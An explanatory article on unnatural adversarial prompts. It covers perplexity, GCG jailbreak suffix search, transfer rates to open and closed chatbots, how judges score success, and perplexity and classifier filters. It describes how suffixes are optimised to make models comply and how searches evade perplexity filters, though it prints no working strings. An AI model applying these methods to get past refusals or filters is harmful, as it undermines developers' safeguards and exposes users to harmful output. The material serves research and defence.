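# Unnatural adversarial prompts and what they show about interpretable surrogates of language models

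## What are unnatural prompts, surrogate models and off-manifold inputs?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. An unnatural prompt has low fluency, meaning that a person finds it unreadable or nearly so, regardless of its effect on a model. Most such prompts do nothing of interest. A few, which researchers find by automated search, make a chatbot answer requests its developers trained it to refuse, and some of those also work on models other than the one used in the search.

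These strings also matter to interpretability, the field that tries to explain what goes on inside neural networks. Interpretability researchers often study a surrogate, a simpler and more readable model that stands in for the network. A surrogate never matches the network everywhere, and some of the mismatches occur on strings that nobody would write. Whether it is reasonable to ignore those mismatches depends a good deal on what "unnatural" means, which is less settled than it seems.

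### Tokens and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still use for measurement, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, the software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats. To score existing text, the software multiplies together the probabilities that the model gave to each token in its place.

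The product is a poor measure of how ordinary a text is, because it shrinks with every added token. Perplexity removes the effect of length by averaging. For a text x of t tokens, Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, give the standard formula:

PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

The sum runs over all t tokens, and each term is the logarithm of a token's probability given everything before it. Perplexity is therefore one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If that mean is 1/20 for a string of 20 tokens, the string's total probability is about 1 in 10²⁶, but its perplexity is only 20. Each token was, on average, as hard to predict as the roll of a fair 20-sided die. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would give every string a perplexity of 50,257. Perplexity can be even higher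 if a model puts most of its probability on the wrong tokens.

Because perplexity is an average over the whole prompt, a long stretch of ordinary text can hide a short stretch of gibberish. The post *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* models a typical attack prompt as a request of about 14.5 tokens with a perplexity of 10, followed by 28 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 25,000. Averaging the logarithms of these perplexities, weighted by length, gives the whole prompt a perplexity of about 1,700. If the same 28 tokens follow a 300-token request, the figure drops to about 20, which is unremarkable for English prose. The calculation assumes that the request has little effect on the probabilities in the gibberish. This is a large assumption, but points simulated this way nearly matched the measured ones. One remedy, used in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial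 Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), is to compute perplexity over short windows and check the highest value.

Perplexity also depends on both the text and the model. Two models with different vocabularies split the same sentence into different tokens and assign those tokens different probabilities, which is why *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) objects to comparing scores across models.

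### The data manifold

Geometry gives another way to distinguish ordinary inputs from unusual ones. Nearly every possible grid of coloured pixels looks like static, and only a small fraction look like a picture of something. Within that fraction, one can often get from one picture to another in small steps, such as turning a head or dimming a light. A manifold is a shape that looks flat at close range, as the Earth's surface does. The manifold hypothesis is the conjecture that many kinds of real data lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. An off-manifold input is one far from the kind of data the model was trained on.

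Text fits this picture badly. There is no halfway point between two tokens, so no small step leads from one sentence to the next. But a model does have an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that places the token as a point in space. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether these points lie on a manifold in four open models. On a surface of d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows as r to the power d, so a plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r should be a straight line with slope d. The researchers looked for tokens around which the slope changes by more than chance would explain, at a significance level of 0.001.

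Robinson and colleagues found 68 such tokens in GPT-2, 54 in Pythia-6.9B, 40 in Mistral-7B and 33 in Llemma-7B, a little over one token in a thousand for each model. Although these tokens are rare, even one sharp point means that a surface isn't smooth. The estimated dimension also varied widely. In GPT-2 it was 20 or less around a quarter of the tokens and 531 or more around another quarter. The tests assume a limit on how sharply the surface bends, so a manifold that bends more sharply remains possible. They also examine single tokens rather than whole texts, although Robinson and colleagues prove that joining tokens into sequences cannot remove the irregularities at every length.

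So natural text may not form a surface that a strange string could lie off. When people call a text off-manifold, they usually mean that some language model assigns it a very low probability, and so a high perplexity. The geometric term makes this score sound more precise than it is.

### Three meanings of "unnatural"

A string can be improbable under a language model, be unreadable to people, or produce activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output) in a region that ordinary text does not reach. Writers often conflate these properties, which may do no harm for a string of random characters but does in other cases.

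A typing error can raise a harmless sentence's perplexity above a threshold for detecting machine-made attacks. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the GPT-2 perplexity of "This film is good" as 136.60 and that of "This film is bad" as 237.38. With one extra letter, "This film is goodd" scores 1,044.97, though it is still easy to read. That exceeds 997, the single GPT-2 cut-off that Alon and Kamfonas found best separated machine-made attacks from ordinary prompts, on a score that penalises missed attacks more than false alarms.

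Their collection of ordinary prompts contained many more cases. Single words and short phrases scored high, especially those with programming code, mathematical expressions, misspelled English, irregular symbols or words from other languages. Some scored ten times as high as the attack prompts, partly because a short prompt gives the model little context for predicting the text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) adds web addresses to the list of naturally improbable text and expresses doubt that one threshold can suit every topic. A sentence in a language that was scarce in the training data is also improbable to the model, even if it is ordinary to people who speak the language.

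An unnatural prompt can also have low perplexity. Some prompts in Alon and Kamfonas's data ended in a long row of exclamation marks, a placeholder that the search had not yet replaced and that had no effect on the model. Nobody writes like that, but these prompts had perplexities below 18 because after a few exclamation marks the next one is easy to predict. The same study included 79 jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model past its refusals) that people had written by hand, and these had perplexities like those of regular text, so low perplexity does not show that a prompt is harmless.

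Comparing a token's surprisal with the model's entropy gives a finer measure of improbability than perplexity alone. Surprisal is minus the logarithm of the token's probability, and entropy is the average surprisal that the model's own distribution implies at that point. After "her name was", entropy is high, so high surprisal for a rare surname is normal. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* reports that the two quantities rise and fall together in ordinary text, but that in machine-made gibberish surprisal is high even where entropy is low. The post subtracts entropy from surprisal, scales the result by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and gets values around −0.2 for the readable requests and around 0.5 for the gibberish. This was an informal project on a few datasets, and it does not show how code or misspellings would score. Still, it suggests that gibberish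 is improbable even where the model expects predictable text, a pattern that perplexity alone does not clearly show.

None of these scores can establish whether an input produces unusual activations, so the activations have to be measured directly. A high-perplexity string might trigger much the same internal processing as plain English. A normal-looking prompt can also disrupt that processing if it contains a glitch token, an odd vocabulary entry that triggers garbled or unrelated output.

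### How a search produces gibberish

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, picked letters and spaces at random with equal probability and got a message that begins "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ", which Plus' *Good looking gibberish* reproduces. Adversarial gibberish looks similar, but every token in it is there because it moved a model's output in an intended direction.

This line of work goes back at least to *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* by Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019). They looked for short sequences that push a model towards a particular prediction when placed in front of any input. Their search starts from filler tokens and uses the gradient, which describes how the model's error would change if a token's embedding changed slightly. From the gradient, it estimates which replacement tokens would most raise the probability of the target prediction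 across a batch of examples, then makes a swap and repeats the process. This use of the gradient comes from HotFlip, an earlier method for attacking text classifiers. Three tokens that make no sense together cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

On another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, a single ordinary English word cut accuracy on one class of examples from around 90% to nearly zero. Wallace and colleagues traced this to a bias in the training data. The same kind of search can thus produce nonsense or an ordinary word, since readability does not affect what it finds.

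Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, applied this approach to chatbots with safety training. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves the user's request unchanged and adds an adversarial suffix, a short string that the search can change. The search tries to make the model begin its reply with a phrase that agrees to the request. They targeted the opening rather than a complete harmful answer because many different answers would count as compliance, and because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. The search uses gradients to shortlist promising token swaps, computes the true effect of a sample of them, keeps the best and repeats. By adding up the results over several requests and models, it can look for one suffix that works for all of them.

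GCG is similar to AutoPrompt, a search method from 2020, but picks candidate swaps slightly differently. With this change, GCG got an open model to produce the target string in 88 of 100 test cases, compared with 25 for AutoPrompt.

GCG minimises the negative log-probability of the compliant opening, given the request and the suffix. No term in this objective rewards grammar, meaning or even real words. With a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens. If ordinary text has a perplexity of about 20, roughly 20²⁰, or 10²⁶, of those strings are typical text. A search that doesn't favour these strings will almost certainly end on a different one. When Alon and Kamfonas generated 1,407 prompts with GCG, nearly 90% had a GPT-2 perplexity above 1,000. After they removed the exclamation-mark placeholders, none had a perplexity below 200.

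Gibberish is therefore a by-product of the search objective, and changing the objective can produce more natural text. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) produced triggers that look natural to people, a year after the nonsensical ones. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* points out that an attacker with access to the model can make the search reward low perplexity too. Some search-made suffixes now look fluent and can match ordinary prompts in whole-prompt perplexity, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) built a detector for them in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*. These suffixes come from the same kind of process as the gibberish, but they are not unnatural in the sense of being unreadable.

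### Surrogates and fidelity

A surrogate is a simpler model, or a readable part of a model, that stands in for the original network so that people can explain or predict what the network does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, goes so far as to treat every explanation of a network as a surrogate. Three kinds matter most for language models:

- A circuit is a subset of the network's own components and the connections between them. Researchers switch off everything else, or replace its output with something uninformative, and check whether the behaviour of interest survives.
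- A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that attaches at one point inside the model. It rewrites the activations there as a combination of a few entries from a long list of features, many of which people can put a name to, and then rebuilds the activations from those entries. The rebuilt version, the reconstruction, is never exact. Researchers can feed it back into the model in place of the original activations, and the model running on reconstructions is then the surrogate.
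- A simplified or distilled network is a separate model, such as a linear formula, a decision tree or a much smaller neural network, that learns to copy the original's outputs.

Readability alone is weak evidence that a surrogate is good. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that sparse autoencoders find apparently meaningful features even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Researchers therefore also measure fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the original model's on a stated set of inputs.

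In the position paper's scheme, one draws questions about the network from some distribution, compares the surrogate's answers with the network's, and averages the error. For a language model, the answers are usually distributions over the next token, commonly compared using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This takes the logarithm of the ratio between the network's probability and the surrogate's for every token, and averages these values weighted by the network's probabilities. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A disagreement is an input on which the surrogate and the network give materially different outputs.

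When a model outputs a single number, a surrogate's fidelity can be measured as the share of variance in that output that it captures. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) fitted linear surrogates to small networks that predict prices and costs. On medical insurance costs, the surrogate captured 92% of the variance in the network's output, but it predicted the real costs less well than a plain linear model fitted without using the network (an R², or share of variance explained, of 0.67 against 0.78). Fidelity measures agreement with the network, whether or not the network is right. In the same study's housing data, fidelity was about 0.65 across the middle 80% of incomes and 0.289 in the lowest tenth. These systems are far simpler than language models, but they make it easy to see that a surrogate's fidelity depends on the inputs used to measure it.

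*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives researchers wide freedom to choose that set, since different purposes call for different questions. Its main requirement is that they state their choice. It also notes that when some surrogate answers every question exactly, removing questions can add to the number of surrogates tied for best, but never reduce it. Two explanations that differ only on strange inputs become equally good once those inputs are removed from the test.

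### The dismissal argument

Leaving out unnatural prompts can still seem reasonable. If fidelity is an average over inputs, it is natural to weight each input by how often it occurs in use, and machine-made gibberish rarely occurs. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) compared queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, with 128 strings from a GCG-based scheme for making "fingerprints", queries that let a model's owner recognise a copy. Perplexity under a small Llama model separated the two groups almost perfectly. If the people in WildChat had been sending such strings at any noticeable rate, the groups would have overlapped.

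That is consistent with Alon and Kamfonas's ordinary prompts of enormous perplexity, as long as we separate the meanings of "unnatural". Everyday high-perplexity inputs, such as code or a misspelled phrase, do reach systems and belong in any fair test of a surrogate. The evidence of rarity is for unreadable strings of the kind a search produces, which are the strings the argument that follows is about.

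1. A surrogate's fidelity matters on the inputs that the system receives.
2. The system almost never receives unnatural strings.
3. Therefore researchers can ignore disagreements between the surrogate and the original on unnatural strings.

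## How often does a gibberish prompt found on one model work on another?

Unnatural prompts are harder to ignore if they transfer to other models or requests. Without transfer, an attacker would need access to the target model's internals, because a search like GCG uses gradients, and would have to run a new search for every request. Transfer can remove either requirement or both.

A suffix can transfer across requests, meaning it works on the same model for requests the search did not use, or across models, meaning it works on a model the search did not use. Transfer across requests is enough for someone attacking an open model, whose weights anyone can download. Closed models such as GPT-4 are available only through their developers' services, so an attacker has to run the gradient search on another model and needs the suffix to transfer to the closed one.

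Transfer across requests is easier than transfer across models. Zou and colleagues searched for a single suffix that worked on 25 harmful requests, then tried it on 100 new ones. On Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, it worked on 98 of them. Another suffix, built the same way on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, worked on 84. A suffix built for only one request can also work on others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examines 1,200 suffixes that GCG built for single requests on Google's small Gemma2-2B model. Most worked on at least 2% of the requests tested, which is a low threshold, and their success rates varied widely.

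### The 2023 results on closed models

The best-known measurements of transfer across models come from Zou and colleagues, who ran their search three times on the same 25 requests. Two runs used Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, and the third added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They then attached each suffix to 388 other requests and sent them to five closed models of the time. They also joined the three suffixes into a fourth, longer one, and counted how many requests succeeded with at least one of the four.

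| Model | Request alone | Better of two Vicuna suffixes | Single Vicuna-and-Guanaco suffix | Three suffixes joined | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 24.2% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 38.4% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 14.4% | 66.0% |

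The paper's headline figures correspond roughly to the last column. Its summary gives up to 84% for the two GPT models, 66% for PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Claude, while its text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. A single short suffix succeeded much less often, no more than 47.4% of the time on GPT-3.5 and about a third of the time on GPT-4. The PaLM-2 figures are also generous because the researchers counted a success if any of eight replies complied. They checked eight because the model's replies varied between attempts.

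Trying several suffixes on GPT-4 helped less than it would have if each had succeeded or failed independently. In that case, the three with separate rates in the table (34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2%) would together have worked on about 65% of requests, but all four together worked on only 46.9%. The suffixes must therefore have tended to succeed on the same requests, and more than half of the requests failed with every suffix. The wording of a request also mattered. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rephrasing each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked.

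GPT-3.5 may have been the easiest target because Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's replies. Zou and colleagues point out that in image recognition, attacks transfer better between a model and a copy that learned from its outputs than between unrelated models. They suggest building similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to test the idea. They also report that suffixes built on Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs did best on average against a group of other models, but that average does not show whether Claude itself became easier to attack.

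A longer search did not reliably improve transfer. In the run with four source models, transfer rose during the first half of the search and then fell, while the suffix's score on the source models levelled off. The search seems to have begun overfitting to those four models.

### Thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, ran a broader test on 13 open-weight models. They took three combinations of source models from the earlier work (Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicunas, and the Vicunas with the Guanacos), ran the search three times on each, and tried the resulting suffixes on the 13 models. They measured the share of requests that drew a harmful reply with the suffix, minus the share that did so without it, and set negative differences to zero. They reported the average of the three suffixes rather than the best.

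The suffixes transferred to only some models. Those from two of the three combinations had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and those from the Vicuna-only combinations had some effect on Guanaco-7B. The average effect was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and Starling-7B-β. Negative differences counted as zero and so could not cancel out positive ones, which means that no suffix raised the rate of harmful replies on these three models. However, each suffix was tested on only 25 requests, the same ones used in the search.

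All three of those models had preference training, which adjusts a model towards replies that people or another model rate more highly. Meade and colleagues found the same resistance in all six preference-trained models they tested. Preference training cannot be the whole explanation, since the suffixes also sometimes failed on OpenChat-3.5-7B, which had no preference training for safety.

Meade and colleagues built suffixes on each of the six preference-trained models, and on three pairs of them, and saw no consistent transfer to the others. Suffixes built on Llama-2-7B did not transfer to Llama-2-13B, or the reverse, although the two belong to the same family. But many of the suffixes did not work even on the models they were built on, which makes them a poor test of transfer. The three built on Llama-2-13B raised its rate of harmful replies by an average of only 4 percentage points. Of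 the three built on both Llama-2 models together, two drew no harmful reply from either. The results are better evidence that GCG often fails on preference-trained models within the study's 24-hour limit than that a successful suffix would work on only one of them.

Meade and colleagues also fine-tuned a base Llama-2-7B model on conversations containing replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat, to see whether the copy would inherit the original's robustness. Across five sets of harmful requests with no suffix attached, the copy gave harmful replies 0.2% of the time on average and the original gave none. Yet GCG reached a high success rate on the copy within its first few steps, while it was slow and much less successful on the original. The copy was as large as the original, so it was no easier to interpret, and each search ran against its own model, so the comparison did not test transfer. It still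 bears on surrogates, because the models' near-perfect agreement on ordinary harmful requests did not show how differently they would respond to attack.

### How the scoring affects the rates

Meade and colleagues regard their results as compatible with the earlier ones. When they followed the original set-up on four open models, they got similar success rates, some higher. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Much of the gap between the studies comes from what each counted as a success and which requests it included.

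To measure an attack's success rate, a person or program must decide which replies the model should have withheld. The easiest way is to look for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and count a success if none appears. Zou and colleagues define success as a reasonable attempt to carry out the request, and say that judging this may require a human. Meade and colleagues describe the metric in that work as phrase-matching and call it brittle. They instead used Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to label replies as harmful or harmless.

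Phrase-matching can count failed attacks as successes and successful ones as failures. In one of Meade and colleagues' examples, a model asked how to steal from a shop opens with an agreeable phrase and then gives tips on preventing theft. Such a reply counts as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase. The list of phrases also includes the word "illegal", so a harmful answer that warns the act is illegal counts as a refusal.

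Phrase-matching seems to produce far more false successes than false refusals. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, scored the same kind of attack with phrase-matching and with GPT-4o as a judge. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, the success rate was 93.3% with phrase-matching and 62.6% with GPT-4o. On Llama-3.2-1B, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%. These were attacks on the source models themselves, so they do not show how far a stricter judge would lower a transfer rate. But a difference of around 30 points is large enough that any comparison of rates from different judges should mention the difference in judging.

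*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that judge models measure robustness unreliably. It warns that a search that uses the judge's verdicts as feedback may find suffixes that exploit the judge's mistakes instead of drawing harmful replies. Plain GCG does not use a judge while it runs, but a researcher who uses one to pick the best of many finished suffixes will tend to favour any that the judge overrates.

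The measured success rate also depends on the choice of requests. Both transfer studies drew on AdvBench, a collection by Zou and colleagues in which 25 of the original requests contain the word "bomb". Meade and colleagues therefore used a more varied subset of 50. Near-duplicate requests can make a suffix that works on one kind of request appear to work on many. Changing the subject can also raise the rate. Tan and colleagues' attack on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, succeeded on 4.0% of AdvBench requests and 12.3% of harmful coding requests, as judged by GPT-4o.

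Reporting the best of several attempts also raises the published figures. Meade and colleagues repeated the earlier test of transfer across requests on Llama-2-7B, using the original phrase-matching score. The best of their three suffixes worked on 59.7% of new requests, but the average was 38.0%. Zou and colleagues had reported 84% for theirs. Taking the best suffix accounts for about 22 of the 46 points between that figure and the average. Meade and colleagues attribute the rest to which 25 requests each group happened to use in the search.

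None of this explains why results differ between target models within one study. Using the same judge, requests and suffixes, Meade and colleagues saw some transfer to MPT-7B-Chat and none to Llama-2-7B.

### A few suffixes that work widely

Suffixes also differ widely in how well they transfer, which averages don't show. In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) built one suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests, using one open model at a time. They then tried every suffix on all 50 requests and on five open models, and used a later version of Llama Guard to judge the results. Fewer than 10% of the suffixes worked broadly across requests and models, but those few worked very well.

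On Llama-2, the suffixes succeeded 34% of the time on the requests they were made for, while the best of the 50 succeeded on 88% of all the requests. On Llama-3, the figures were 2% and 18%. Even a suffix picked at random did better across all the requests than the suffixes did on their own. This is odd, because if the search always found the best possible string, a suffix made for a request would work at least as well on it as one made for another request.

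Huang and colleagues conclude that the search usually stops far from the best string. When they restarted GCG ten times with different random seeds, the strength of the resulting suffixes varied a good deal. Part of this variation was luck, and part depended on the request, since some requests reliably gave stronger suffixes than others. They also suspect that the standard objective, making the model open with a compliant phrase, guides the search poorly.

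The gain from choosing the best suffix was even larger for transfer across models. On one version of Mistral-7B, the highest transfer rate rose from 22% when each suffix was used on its own request to 82% when the best suffix was used on every request. On Vicuna it rose from 50% to 94%. Llama-2 and Llama-3 remained hard to attack with suffixes found on other models, which fits what Meade and colleagues saw on Llama-2.

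These best-suffix rates are somewhat inflated, since Huang and colleagues chose each suffix using the same 50 requests they scored it on. On 50 new requests, an ordinary GCG suffix from Llama-3 worked 20% of the time on GPT-3.5, 2% on GPT-4o and never on GPT-4. An earlier version of the study, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, reports a much higher rate for GPT-3.5, where the best of 50 suffixes built on Llama-2 worked on half of the requests. Besides coming from a different source model, that suffix was selected for its success on GPT-3.5, so its rate is closer to what an attacker could achieve by trying all 50 than to what one suffix chosen in advance would achieve.

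### Transfer to newer models

Huang and colleagues also report transfer rates as high as 76% on GPT-4o and 90% on DeepSeek's reasoning model. They got these rates by changing the search objective so that it also acts on the source model's internal refusal signal. The 76% comes from combining this objective with AutoDAN, a method that evolves more readable prompts. With GCG's unreadable suffixes, the changed objective reached 22% on GPT-4o and 30% on GPT-4, compared with 2% and 0% for ordinary GCG. A low rate for one search method is therefore weak evidence that a model resists gibberish in general.

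More recently, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured transfer across model families in *TrapSuffix*. They built suffixes on three open models, using a search designed to produce transferable strings, and tested them on seven other models. The requests came from JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful prompts, and GPT-4o judged the replies.

| Target model | Suffixes from Qwen-2.5-7B | Suffixes from Llama-3-8B | Suffixes from Vicuna-13B |
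|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| Gemma-7B | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| Qwen2-14B | 3% | 16% | 2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 25% | 47% | 48% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 22% | 20% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 5% | 14% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 4% | 11% | 3% |

The success rate depends on both the source model and the target model. Suffixes found on Vicuna worked about half the time on Yi-1.5-9B but almost never on Gemini-2.0-Flash, while suffixes found on Qwen worked on about a fifth of the requests to Gemini-2.0-Flash. The Qwen suffixes did worse on the larger Qwen model than on any other target, even though both Qwen models come from the same developer.

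Llama-3-8B was the hardest of the three source models to attack directly, with a success rate of 38%, compared with 89% for Qwen and 81% for Vicuna. Yet its suffixes transferred best on average, to both the open and the closed targets. Strings built on a well-defended model can therefore work on other models, though Meade and colleagues' failed searches might suggest otherwise. Perhaps a string that works on a resistant model relies less on that model's peculiarities, but these figures aren't enough to confirm this.

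GPT-3.5 was the easiest closed target in 2023 but had become a hard one, with suffixes found on Vicuna working on 2% of requests. The comparison with 2023 is loose because the judge, the requests and the search method all changed. OpenAI may also have changed the model. Meade and colleagues had given this possibility as a reason not to rely on closed models, since outsiders cannot tell when a company has patched a model against known strings or put a filter in front of it.

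Du and colleagues fine-tuned each source model to install their own defence against adversarial suffixes, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Suffixes from the original model then had no success on the fine-tuned one, a result they describe as near-zero transfer between base and LoRA-adapted models. The harmful requests used in the fine-tuning came from the same benchmark as the test, so the result shows only that the defence stopped those suffixes on those requests. It does not show whether suffixes would still work on a model adapted for an ordinary task. Suffixes built on a defended model could also still work on other models. Those built on the defended Qwen model worked on Yi-1.5-9B 51% of the time, compared with 25% for those built on the undefended one.

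The newest models tested in these studies date from 2025, so the rates don't show how often such prompts would work on the leading models of 2026 or get past the filters that companies now place around them.

### One working string is enough

An average transfer rate describes the typical suffix, but an attacker can generate many and use the best one. If 5% of suffixes work broadly, which is within Huang and colleagues' bound of under 10%, someone who generates 50 independently has about a 92% chance of getting at least one that does. The chance is lower if the search runs on a source model whose suffixes rarely transfer. The attacker also has to find out which suffix works, either by testing them on the target, whose operator may notice the repeated queries, or by testing them on other models and hoping that the ranking carries over.

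Success rates rise when an attacker can try several suffixes on the same request. Huang and colleagues used their changed objective to compare one suffix with up to 50 per request on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. Success rose from 43% to 71% on OpenAI's o1-mini, and from 25% to 65% on a version of Llama-3 trained to resist such attacks.

Some gibberish strings work on models that were not used to find them, but how often depends heavily on the source model, the target model and the string, so a high rate on one model is poor evidence about another. A low rate does not show that a model is safe, either. Claude 2 was the most resistant closed model in the 2023 study, but the four suffixes together still succeeded on 2.1% of requests, or about eight of 388, while the model complied with none of the requests without a suffix.

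## Do gibberish prompts still get past deployed systems and their filters?

A string that would work on a company's model can still fail, because the company can check the prompt before the model reads it and the reply before the user sees it. These checks stop most plain gibberish, although researchers have got past both kinds. There is little evidence on whether anyone outside research sends gibberish to these systems.

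### Rejecting improbable text

The obvious defence is to reject any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. In 2023, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested this on five open chatbots, using each model's own probabilities. It set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. Without a suffix, all of those requests would therefore pass the filter, and only the chatbot's training could stop them. A second version checked the prompt in windows of ten tokens.

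Without a filter, the GCG attack succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 96% on Guanaco-7B. The plain filter let through 1% of the attack prompts on one model and none on the others. The windowed filter let through none on any model.

The filters would also have blocked some harmless prompts from ordinary users. On AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions, the plain filter flagged 6.3% of prompts on average and the windowed one 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on the model. The study calls dropping one benign query in ten untenable and suggests passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

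The plain filter's false alarms look worse when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 were a gibberish attack, the filter would stop about 630 ordinary prompts for every attack it caught.

The same study also tried to evade the filter by making the search favour low perplexity as well as a compliant reply. When the search gave perplexity much weight, the attack stopped working. With less weight, nearly all the prompts got past the plain filter and about 20% got past the windowed one, but they succeeded only about as often as requests with no suffix. One variant did better, with an average success rate of 52%, and 32% of its prompts got past the windowed filter. The study concluded that the search methods of 2023 struggled to meet both goals, and left open whether better methods would meet them. The fluent suffixes that Alshaalan and Rodrigues built their detector for suggest that better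 methods can.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a later paper from Google, reports a similar limit. It covers attacks that hide instructions in material a model reads for a user, such as an email. A filter with a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against a search that produced unreadable text, but poorly against one that produced readable text. The filter need not add much computation, because a model already calculates the necessary probabilities. Its main drawbacks are therefore that it blocks some ordinary prompts and misses fluent attacks.

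### Why a strict threshold is expensive

Short prompts are a problem for perplexity filters because perplexity is an average over tokens. Suppose a model gives each token in a prompt a probability of 1/20, except for one odd token with a probability of 1/100,000. Without the odd token, the perplexity would be 20. With it, the perplexity is about 22 if the prompt has 100 tokens and about 110 if it has five. A single typing error or rare name can therefore push a short question over a filter's threshold when a long question with the same error would stay under it.

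Checking a long prompt in windows makes this worse, because it treats the prompt as a series of short ones. In the example, the ten-token window containing the odd token would have a perplexity of about 47. A windowed filter can therefore flag a web address or a line of code in an otherwise plain message.

Code and mixed-language prompts are harder to deal with because improbable text is normal in them. A variable name can be almost any string, and it is hard to predict where a speaker will switch languages mid-sentence. A threshold set using English prose will repeatedly flag these users' prompts, but raising it until those prompts pass will also let through some machine-made suffixes.

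Alon and Kamfonas tried to avoid this trade-off by training a small classifier on both a prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. Length helps because many ordinary prompts with very high perplexity are only a few words long, while GCG prompts are longer because they contain a full request as well as a suffix. In their test, the classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks. The reported scores imply about one false alarm among some 26,000 ordinary prompts, far better than any single threshold they tried.

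Most of those ordinary prompts came from research datasets of questions and instructions, and Alon and Kamfonas say that data reflecting the full range of real use would be better. Their attacks came from one search method with its default settings, so the classifier may have learned features specific to that method's output, which an attacker could change. It also missed all 23 hand-written jailbreaks in the test.

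Even an imperfect perplexity filter restricts what an attacker can send. For this reason, *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* describes low perplexity as a de facto constraint on attacks, and many newer search methods include it as a requirement. Attackers therefore have a reason to write prompts that perplexity cannot distinguish from ordinary ones.

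### Learning to recognise suffixes

A filter can instead be trained to recognize adversarial suffixes. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) introduces one that splits a prompt into sentence-like segments and uses BERT, a small language model from 2018, to classify each as ordinary or adversarial. The filter then deletes the adversarial segments and sends the rest to the chatbot. If the original request was harmful, the chatbot should refuse it as usual.

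BERT was trained on about 419,000 machine-made suffixes combined with ordinary instructions. Many of the suffixes came from AmpleGCG, a language model trained to write them, which is much faster than running a separate GCG search for each. Khachaturov and Mullins tested the filter on harmful requests, each with 20 suffixes, and counted an attack as successful if any of the 20 worked.

| Target model | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
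|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, original AmpleGCG | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, newer AmpleGCG | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4, newer AmpleGCG | 18.4% | 3.9% |

The paper's summary gives a success rate below 4% with the filter, which does not fit the GPT-3.5 result. In one failure on that model, the filter removed most of the suffix but left two ordinary English words, which were enough to get a harmful reply. Khachaturov and Mullins blame the model's weak safety training. But a user would still get the harmful reply, and the filter works only if the chatbot refuses whatever remains of the prompt.

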